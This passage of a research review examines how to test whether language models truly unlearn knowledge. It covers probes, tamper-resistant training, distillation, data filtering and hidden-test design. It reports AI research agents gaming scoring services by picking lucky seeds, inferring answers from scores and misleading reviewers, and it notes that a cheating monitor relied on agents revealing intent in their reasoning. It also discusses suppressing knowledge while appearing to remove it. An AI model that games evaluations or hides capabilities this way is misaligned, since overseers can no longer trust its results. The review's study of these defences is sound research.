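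Internal readings become much less informative once a search optimizes for them. For example, a probe at the layer that RMU scrambles might find little even though the knowledge is still recoverable. A linear probe also misses information that a layer encodes nonlinearly, and a probe on only a late layer can miss information in earlier ones.

Gao, Unal and colleagues met a related problem when they designed unlearning methods to do better on probes. They tied the final layer's weights to the average features of each class, which stops a method from hiding a class by changing that layer alone. Combined with an older method called UNSIR, this lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, less than half the figure for the reference model, which never saw the class. Combined with random labels, it produced a model that still identified the forgotten class 80.7% of the time in the ordinary test.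 They report that their methods consistently score below the reference model on probes, but their table shows this in only 19 of 30 cases. Where the methods do score lower, falling that far below the reference model is another form of overshoot.

### Agents with memory and search

A language model working as an agent can look things up in stored notes or search results. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended TOFU to test unlearning in this setting. They unlearned 5% of TOFU's fictional authors, then gave the models a memory store, a search tool that covers a fixed set of local pages, or both. Each cell gives Qwen3-8B's forget score, then its retain score, as token F1 out of 100. Token F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. "KL" is gradient ascent with a term that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

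| Method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL has the lowest forget score when the model works alone and the highest in the complete agent. A developer who chose a method by testing the model alone would have picked KL, which revealed the most after deployment.

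The low forget scores with search are weak evidence of forgetting, because the retain scores fell too and between 24% and 58% of Qwen3-8B's answers in that condition were empty. Search doesn't explain KL's high forget score in the complete agent, because that agent used the search tool on only 0.5% of the forget questions.

This leaves the memory, but the paper is inconsistent about what it contained. According to the text, the memory and search pages were built from the same author profiles, but according to a figure caption, neither ever held the forgotten facts. If the memory held those facts, the agent looked them up, and the result is not evidence about the weights. If it didn't, notes about other authors may have helped the model produce answers that unlearning had suppressed. The notes may also have improved its phrasing, which raises word overlap even when the fact is wrong.

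A positive result for a complete agent shows that the system can answer, but not where the answer came from. To find out, the tester has to switch off the memory and tools one at a time and record what each returned. A negative result counts only if the agent still uses its tools properly on retained subjects. For a privacy request, testing the complete agent may matter more than any reading of the weights, since deleting a fact from the model achieves little if the agent still has it in a file.

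### Costs and weaknesses of the tests

The order of cost is approximate, and the last column is a judgment based on the results above.

| Test, from cheap to costly | Main cost | What it can detect | How easily a search could learn to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Converting the model and repeating existing questions | Answers that rounding restores | Very easily, through the learning rate, rounding or LoRA |
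| Repeated sampling | 100 or more answers per question | Answers likelier than in a reference model | Easily, by training on the answers that leak |
| Reworded and reversed questions | Writing and checking new questions | Forgetting tied to one form of words | Easily if the search sees the question types |
| Harmless neighbouring questions | Expert checking | Damage that a broad exam misses | Easily, by hiding knowledge instead of removing it |
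| Optimized prompts | A prompt search for each model, often with access to weights | Knowledge that unusual prompts can reach | Moderately, often by damaging the whole subject |
| Related facts | Many questions per fact, plus a judge | Answers that someone could work out | With difficulty, if neighbouring facts must survive |
| Internal readings | Training probes on the unlearned model and a reference model | Information in the layers the probe reads | Easily, if the search knows the layer and type of probe |
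| Complete agent | Building the system and tracing its sources | Answers available from any part of the system | Easily, by breaking tool use, unless retained tasks must still work |

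## Putting removal itself into the score

The scores that EvoMU and the FML-bench agents optimized don't depend on whether forgotten knowledge can return. The obvious remedy is to briefly retrain each candidate, test it again on the forgotten questions, and rank it lower the more it recovers. Researchers have tried something close to this within a single training run, and their results suggest what a search would find.

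### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It begins with an ordinary unlearning step that, much like RMU, pushes the activations on forget-set text towards random vectors. Then it repeats a cycle 750 times. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the attack is working at points along the way. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. With $\theta$ for the original weights, it minimizes

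$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term depends on the model after the attack, and the second protects the model's other abilities. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would affect the result of 64 training steps is impractical, so the program takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

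The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the loss explode for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over the vocabulary.

They applied TAR to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and tested it with 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on unrelated MMLU subjects.

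| Method | MMLU subjects | Biology before attacks | Biology after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR, first step only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR, complete | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR resisted the attacks far better than the other methods, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 13 points. It also requires at least 48,000 simulated attack steps, compared with 300 training steps for EvoMU's WMDP loss.

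The resistance depends heavily on which attacks the program simulates. One test attack fine-tunes the model on retain-set text before moving to forget-set text. It raised biology accuracy to 58.7% against an early version of TAR that had not trained on this attack. Adding a short version of the attack to training lowered that figure to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it also shows how little protection TAR gave against an unfamiliar attack. They report uneven resistance to LoRA-like fine-tuning and to some learning rates outside the range used in training. In 1,000-step attacks, TAR's resistance also varies with how the program shuffles the data. Tests for the first release did not reveal this because a bug made the test attacks reuse shuffling orders from training.

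Representation noising (RepNoise), an earlier defence that makes a model's activations on harmful text look like noise, has similar weaknesses. Roger reported that it fails once the attacker chooses a suitable learning rate, and that TAR fails against LoRA. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that RepNoise weakened considerably as retraining continued. On WMDP it withstood some kinds of retraining, but slightly disturbing the weights first made it much more vulnerable.

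Later tests have had similarly poor results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models, including a published TAR model and four others with special defences, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. It scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by at most 10%. The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74. These tests measure refusal, so they show that resistance to tampering breaks down but not how much knowledge the models contain.

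### Resistance without removal

A search that rewards low accuracy after retraining would favour methods like TAR. Roger has argued that success of this kind would be worse than failure. If a developer could make a model truly resistant to fine-tuning, they could train it to answer questions about a hazardous subject only when the prompt contains a password. The knowledge would still be in the weights, but someone who retrained the model without knowing the password would not recover it. If the developer used the same method without a password and the model passed the retraining test, Roger would still suspect that the knowledge was there.

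This may already have happened with TAR. After its first step, attacks brought biology accuracy back to 61.6%. The second step lowered that to 35.2% by minimizing a loss that depends on the attacked model's predictions. The loss has no term for whether the weights still contain the knowledge. Some knowledge may have disappeared during the 750 updates, but it is at least as likely that TAR only made it harder to reach.

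Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when an attack fails to restore the forgotten knowledge, the attacked model does badly on other subjects too. In one attack, the model's predictions stayed almost evenly spread over the vocabulary for about 200 steps. The researchers consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's abilities as the attacker's responsibility. But it is a serious problem for testers, who can't detect the damage by checking the model before retraining begins.

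Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) give Roger's argument some further support in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They found that models hardened against fine-tuning, including models trained with TAR, still contain harmful knowledge that people can reach without fine-tuning. The knowledge was bound to remain, since the hardening was meant to preserve refusals and not to delete anything, but the result confirms that a defence against fine-tuning can leave it in place.

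On the other hand, Roger expects full resistance to fine-tuning to remain out of reach, because an attacker can gain a lot with even modest effort. The results from Hossain and colleagues fit this view. If this is right, a thorough retraining test remains informative. But a search only has to find a method that withstands the attacks in its score, and a loop that tests many candidates has enough compute for only a few attacks on each. Layered unlearning has already passed one narrow version of the retraining test even though another version could still recover knowledge from the model.

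JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, is a hard case to classify. As well as resisting retraining, it gave away little after compression to 8 or 4 bits. Yet its loss only teaches the answer "No idea", and does so very gently at first. With $q$ for the probability the model gives to the next token of "No idea", the size of the gradient at the model's outputs is

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

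A more common loss, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives $2(1-q)$. At $q = 0.001$, the two values are about 0.007 and 2. The paper credits the smaller starting value with keeping the model useful and close to the original. That is good, but it gives no particular reason to expect that the facts are gone.

Either removal or resistance to retraining could explain JensUn's results. Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers suggests a way to distinguish them. A tester could repeat it with JensUn as the unlearning method, knowing that the facts were still in the frozen layers. If retraining failed to recover those facts, passing the retraining test would be weak evidence that JensUn had removed knowledge. The same control would work for any method a search proposes that trains the model's weights.

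### Matching the reference model's outputs

A search could reward similarity to the reference model instead of resistance. This would at least prevent the overshoot seen in EvoMU. Lee and colleagues tested the ideal case, in which the unlearned model behaves almost exactly like the reference model.

The experiments used models small enough to train from scratch. In one, the original model had 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The reference model, which the paper calls the "oracle", was trained only on the English. In the other experiment, a model with 300 million weights learned all four arithmetic operations, while its reference model learned only addition and subtraction. The aim was to remove Korean from the first model, and multiplication and division from the second.

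Lee and colleagues then trained each original model to match the reference model's probabilities for every next token, on both the retain and the forget data, which reduced the difference between them almost to zero. They trained a second model from random weights to imitate the reference model in the same way. They then retrained all three models on the forget data for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could have reached at each point.

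At every learning rate, the original model that had learned to imitate the reference model regained the forgotten ability much faster than the reference model did. The imitating model that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the reference model. Because both imitating models had learned to match the same outputs, the difference must come from what the original weights still contained.

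This is a serious limit on any score calculated from a model's answers. Forget quality and FADE could both be perfect while the knowledge remained in the weights. Matching the reference model is still a better goal than pushing scores to zero, but it can't show that the knowledge was removed. The comparison is strong because the reference model received exactly the same retraining. However, the models were small and the experiments tested broad skills, not individual facts, so the size of the effect may differ in large models.

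### Distillation into new weights

The random-weight result also suggests a method based on distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it can gain knowledge only from the teacher's outputs or the training text. When the teacher's outputs reveal nothing about the forgotten subject, we have good reason to expect that the student lacks that knowledge, even if the teacher's weights still contain it.

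A real developer has no reference model to use as the teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore used teachers unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt pushes predictions on forget-set text towards an even spread over the vocabulary. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model.

How well this worked depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model solved about 87% of both the problems to keep and the problems to forget. The teacher made with MaxEnt solved 80% of the problems to keep and 1.3% of those to forget, while the one made with RMU solved 62% and 6.8%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less. A teacher that occasionally gives a forbidden answer can pass it on to the student, so sampling the teacher repeatedly before distillation is a useful check.

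Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them and then repairs the model by distillation. With $N$ for random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

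At $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely random. Raising $\alpha$ slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computation used. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

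The reduction in computation may be smaller than those percentages suggest, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and each distillation step also requires computing the teacher's predictions. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about a third to the computation per step, which would raise the range to about 80% to 107%.

Results were weaker on a real pretrained model. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining. UNDO slowed relearning, but RepNoise and another method designed for robustness achieved similar trade-offs between forgetting and ability. Stronger damage was impractical because the repaired model lost too much ability. MMLU accuracy after repair was 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% at $\alpha = 0.35$ and 25% at $\alpha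 = 0.6$, compared with 55% for the original model.

There is also much less reason to expect removal at this setting. Without noise, the damage multiplies every weight by 0.75, which anyone could reverse by dividing by 0.75. Any removal must therefore happen during the short distillation that follows. Lee and colleagues expect companies with more computing power and the original training data to do better, which is plausible, but they don't test it in their paper.

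### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

Developers can also avoid the problem by never teaching the model the unwanted knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

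The filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after pretraining. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is a cleaner test of what the weights contain because it teaches almost nothing about the subject. The filtered models' scores did not rise, while the scores of models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, quickly recovered.

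These models also provide a rare measurement of how a model that lacks the tested knowledge scores on WMDP. The unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the biology questions correctly and the strongly filtered one 39.9%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some knowledge may have slipped through the filter, but many questions are also easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. On questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone, the filtered model scored 34.7%. So a search that pushes accuracy down to 25% is probably overshooting the reference model on WMDP too.

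Roger had hoped teaching a model false facts might also work, since a model that can't tell which of its facts are true is almost as harmless as an ignorant one. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding rewritten biology papers full of errors to the last phase of pretraining. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the papers made the models better at guessing the answers to multiple-choice biology questions.

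Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text, which is difficult when it appears inside otherwise harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which trains on all the text but confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete.

Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the forget topic. When the model trains on text labelled as that topic, the program sets the gradients of all other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change. On text labelled as safe, it switches the reserved weights off, which teaches the rest of the network to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

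Unlabelled text about the forget topic also changes mostly the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already handle that topic. This makes the method more tolerant of labelling errors than filtering is. In tests on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. They then retrained it on biology articles until it predicted them as well as an ordinary model did. This took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. A model trained without just the biology articles needed 85 million, and one that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million. The comparison with filtered models shows that SGTM's model relearns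 about as slowly as one that never read the articles. SGTM's masking slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

Both approaches require the developer to choose the forget topic before pretraining, so neither can help someone who downloads a finished model or receives a deletion request a year later.

### The cost of one candidate

An ordinary search needs little compute to test each candidate. EvoMU tried 65 losses in 20 to 40 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about half a GPU-hour each. The following estimates show how many candidates a compute budget covers when each one must also undergo retraining or distillation.

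The table's estimates assume a model with about 7 billion weights, treat all recent graphics processors (GPUs) as equally fast, and scale running times in proportion to model size. Lee and colleagues needed about 8 minutes for one retraining run on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2.6 billion weights, so a run on the larger model should take about 20 minutes. A small set of attacks is 12 runs, enough for six learning rates on two splits of the facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test. A large set is 360 runs, which matches the nine attacks and 40 settings in *TamperBench*. The short distillation is UNDO as applied to WMDP, which took 7 hours for the smaller model. For distillation into new weights, the table uses 70% of the GPU-hours needed for pretraining, which O'Brien and colleagues report as about 15,600 per run.

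| Work for each candidate | GPU-hours | Candidates for 30 GPU-hours | Candidates for 20,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and benchmark | 0.5 | 60 | 40,000 |
| The same, plus 12 retraining runs | 4.5 | 6 | 4,400 |
| The same, plus 360 retraining runs | 120.5 | 0 | 165 |
| Unlearning, short distillation, benchmark and 12 retraining runs | 23.5 | 1 | 850 |
| Unlearning and distillation into new weights | 10,900 | 0 | 1 |
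| Pretraining on filtered data | 15,600 | 0 | 1 |

Automating the search for unlearning methods therefore takes little compute only if the score doesn't measure removal. A search the size of EvoMU's would need about 290 GPU-hours with the small set of attacks. Many research groups could still run that, but a search can find methods that resist 12 attacks without removing anything. With the large set, it would need about 7,800 GPU-hours, half the compute used to pretrain the model. Longer attacks would take even more. One of the 10,000-step attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took 17 hours on two processors, about as much computation as EvoMU's whole search.

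The methods we have the best reason to expect will remove knowledge need so much compute that the budget covers only one candidate, so a search would have nothing to choose between. Experimenting on small models would help. Pretraining the 300-million-weight arithmetic model took one processor two to three days, so 20,000 GPU-hours would cover roughly 300 such runs. But Roger warned that small models imperfectly predict how well filtering will work in a large one.

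These methods take much less compute when a developer uses them once instead of searching over them. A company that already plans to distil a model into a smaller one can unlearn the teacher first with little extra compute. An automated search could help find the teacher, and ordinary scores would be more appropriate here than for judging removal, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and never receives its weights. The search would still have to test for rare leaks and for damage, which the student would also copy. Filtering also adds little compute for a company that is about to pretrain a model anyway. Even the most compute-intensive filter that O'Brien and colleagues used added only 0.83% to the computation, or about 130 GPU-hours, roughly the same as testing one candidate with the large set of attacks.

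## Arranging the tests around the search

A search can learn to pass any removal test that counts towards its score, so whoever runs the search has to decide which tests to withhold from it and who does the scoring. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did safety research against a numerical score. The first shows how such a score fails, and the second tries out a set of defences.

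### A scoring service open to everyone

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a copy trained on correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

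The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Some gamed the evaluation by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, selecting lucky random seeds, or learning about the answers from the scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

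The methods transferred unevenly. The best one, found on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, one of the top methods gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues tried only one idea there, in a simple form, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

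A finding more relevant to unlearning is that, on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on questions meant to expose overfitting. Each test set included such questions, which were harder or came from a different source. New questions of a familiar kind are therefore not enough, and Wen and colleagues advise testing on entirely new datasets.

### The defences in the August study

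In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

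The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator computes how much of the distance to a perfect score the method has covered:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{\mathrm{optimum}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

The agents optimized the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

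Other defences restricted the agents' access. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the paper so that nobody could adjust the explanation to fit the results. One monitor, a language model, checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the paper. A separate evaluator scored only approved code and returned only summary figures. The operating system blocked the agents from reading another benchmark, which their instructions never named.

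The researchers used that hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it validation data. They therefore saved another test, Petri, for the end and did not use its results to select anything. In Petri, an AI auditor invents scenarios and questions the model over several turns.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the behaviour. All ten leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for the audit nearly always did better under Petri too.

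A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had re-run the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. One re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method. The true number may be higher, since the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

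The evidence for using several benchmarks comes from runs that used only one. A team that optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) closed 70.9% of the distance on it, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and on a third the distance grew by 11.9%. Three other teams each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark. Each improved on its own benchmark, but its average change on the measures it hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the other defences in this way.

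All ten targets are behaviours, and none is knowledge removal. Unlearning appears only as one of the techniques the agents read about. This limits how much of the design applies to unlearning, because a hidden test of behaviour is the right check for a change in behaviour but can't distinguish removed knowledge from thoroughly suppressed knowledge.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent in a way that makes the measurement less valid, whatever the model understood or intended. This definition is useful here because an agent may follow every rule and still propose a method that suppresses knowledge while appearing to remove it. The method's high score wouldn't measure removal.

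### A gate that misses large losses

The August study disqualified any method that damaged general ability. The evaluator tested each model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval.

Two intervals separate only if the difference exceeds about $1.96\,(s_1 + s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors. At an accuracy of 65%, that is about 11 points with 300 questions and 13 with 200. Chen and colleagues give the same range and say that passing the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. All ten reported models passed even though instruction-following fell in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

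This would be a serious weakness in an unlearning search, where collateral damage is one of the main things to measure. EvoMU's WMDP model lost 12 points on MMLU, so it would narrowly fail the gate with 300 questions but pass with 200. Optimization also pushes candidates towards the limit of what a gate allows. When Chen and colleagues ran a longer search on a model with 72 billion weights, the winner passed the gate against refusing harmless requests by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10.

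A better gate passes a candidate only if the data rule out a loss larger than, say, 3 points. A model that has lost nothing needs about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of passing, treating the two models' results as independent samples. MMLU's test set is large enough, with 14,042 questions. The gate should also cover the subjects closest to the forget set. Real removal may lower scores there, so on those subjects the candidate should be compared with the reference model where one exists.

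### What an unlearning search may see

The agents in the August study never saw a benchmark question, but an unlearning method needs the forget set as input. The solution is to have agents submit a program instead of a model. They develop it on one forget set, and the evaluator runs it on others they have never seen. A program that has to work on unfamiliar facts can't contain their answers. This setup would have prevented the overlap between training and test questions in EvoMU's WMDP experiment.

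The geometric mean is worth keeping, but the perfect score has to change. Applied to EvoMU's results on TOFU-5%, the August formula gives 0.99 for the two forgetting measures, and only 0.71 for the reference model. It would reward the same overshoot as EvoMU's own score. One remedy is to measure how much of the distance to the reference model a candidate has removed:

$$\mathrm{match}(b) = \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{reference}_b|}{|\mathrm{original}_b - \mathrm{reference}_b|}\right)$$

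The reference model now scores 1, NPO 0.84, SimNPO 0.81 and EvoMU 0.51. NPO still shouldn't win, because it lost about half of its ROUGE-L score on the retain set, and a proper gate would reject it. None of the three methods does well on both this score and the retain set, and a search should be able to report that.

Withholding individual questions protects against memorized answers, but the evaluator also needs to withhold whole families of tests to catch methods that fit only one kind. For example, the search might use the ordinary scores, reworded questions and compression, while the evaluator withholds retraining and optimized prompts. The evaluator should also save some retraining formats for the end, since layered unlearning resisted retraining on multiple-choice questions better than retraining on raw text.

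Agents that read the literature will know that retraining tests exist, so the evaluator has to keep the facts, attack settings and results secret. An agent could also build its own retraining test and optimize against it, as TAR does. If a candidate's frozen description includes training against simulated retraining, then retraining no longer counts as a withheld family for that candidate, and the evaluator has to rely on other tests. The code monitor should check for such training, and for any component that filters prompts or answers without changing the weights.

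### Limiting how often anyone consults the hidden tests

A hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each result affects what the search tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this on data with random labels, which no classifier can predict correctly more than half the time. An analyst used 10,000 held-out examples to choose 500 variables, then tested the resulting classifier on the same examples. Its accuracy appeared to be over 63%.

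Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the held-out data. It compares a result on the visible data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the visible figure, which the analyst already has. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

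*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar rule for competition leaderboards. The Ladder reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, its worst-case error grows as $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. On 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so it did little harm to honest competitors.

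Several agents working in parallel should share one Ladder, because agents that exchange findings are in effect one participant with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

These guarantees need more data than removal tests usually have. For 65 submissions and 157 questions, the expression in the Ladder's error bound is 0.30, or 30 percentage points, before any constant factor. For small tests, it is safer to reveal almost nothing to the search. Dwork and colleagues analyse a second method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no. If a bad candidate has probability $\beta$ of passing on fresh data, its chance of passing after the search has already consulted the test is at most $\beta$ times the number of different answer histories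 the search could have received.

If a search stops at its first pass, it reaches a fifteenth candidate only after fourteen failures, and the bound for that candidate remains $\beta$. If it stops at its second pass instead, 15 histories could lead to the fifteenth candidate, and with no limit on passes there are $2^{14}$, or 16,384. A search that stops at its first pass can therefore use the ordinary correction for testing 15 candidates, even though each failure influenced what it tried next. This correction covers only luck in the choice of questions, and a suppressor that the test can't detect has a high $\beta$ from the start.

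### Calibration with known cases

Evaluators should try a removal test on models with known histories before using it on any candidate. The original model, placed behind a filter that blocks its answers, must fail when the evaluator tests its weights, and the reference model must pass. If the filtered model passes, the test can't detect hidden knowledge. If the reference model fails, the test is probably teaching the model the answers or using too strict a threshold.

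The filter is an easy case, so the evaluator should add harder ones. Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays stored in frozen layers is a good choice because the suppression is in the weights. The evaluator should also include a wrecked model, and should not classify its knowledge as either removed or hidden.

A handful of known cases is too few to estimate error rates well. If 29 independent suppressors all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of suppressors of that kind would pass. The earlier calculation of how many winners remove anything assumed a 10% pass rate for suppressors. If 14 independent reference models all pass, the tester can be equally confident that more than 80% of such models would pass. The bound for suppressors applies only to the kind tested, and a search may find one unlike any in the calibration set.

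Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, come closest to such a calibration in published work. They audit claims that a method achieves a given $\varepsilon$, meaning that no outcome is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the unlearned model as with a retrained one, or the reverse. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, nobody can distinguish the two models.

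Their auditor divides some of the data into batches and randomly chooses half of them. It trains a model on the chosen batches and the retain set, applies the unlearning method to those batches, and then guesses from the unlearned model which batches it chose. It may abstain when it is unsure. If the unlearning is perfect, about half of its guesses should be right. The auditor repeats the process with a new random choice each time and converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, with a controlled rate of false alarms.

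On image classifiers and models of Shakespeare's text, two methods with mathematical guarantees had very small bounds. Methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, often had bounds above 50. Since $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, a guarantee that weak would be worthless. Methods with guarantees should have smaller bounds, so this result is good evidence that the auditor works. But Sarmasarkar and colleagues' auditor can only refute a claim of unlearning, because a small bound may mean either that the method works or that the auditor's guesses were poor.

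The auditor needs to run the whole process of training and unlearning many times, which is impractical for facts from pretraining but feasible for invented facts learned in fine-tuning. The auditor also uses fresh random forget sets, a practice worth copying whenever a search re-runs its best-scoring methods.

### What the weights alone cannot prove

Even a perfect set of tests on one model can't always show what data it was trained on. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different data can produce the same weights. Training averages gradients over small batches of examples, and a batch that contains a deleted example can have nearly the same average as one without it. Someone can therefore leave a model unchanged and write a plausible training history that omits the deleted example.

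They conclude that a definition based on where the weights end up is wrong, because a developer could satisfy it by doing nothing. An outsider can audit only the claim that the developer ran a particular algorithm, and they suggest checking this with cryptographic proof of computation. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also holds that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes a criterion that testers can check statistically on a model's outputs.

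The argument is strong against claims about which data produced a given model, but weaker against removal tests, which try to recover knowledge. If a developer left the model unchanged and forged its history, retraining on other authors would still bring back "Porto". Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, however, depends on what the weights would have been if the answer had been different. An evaluator can't determine that from one set of weights, and so has to run the method repeatedly on facts chosen at random.

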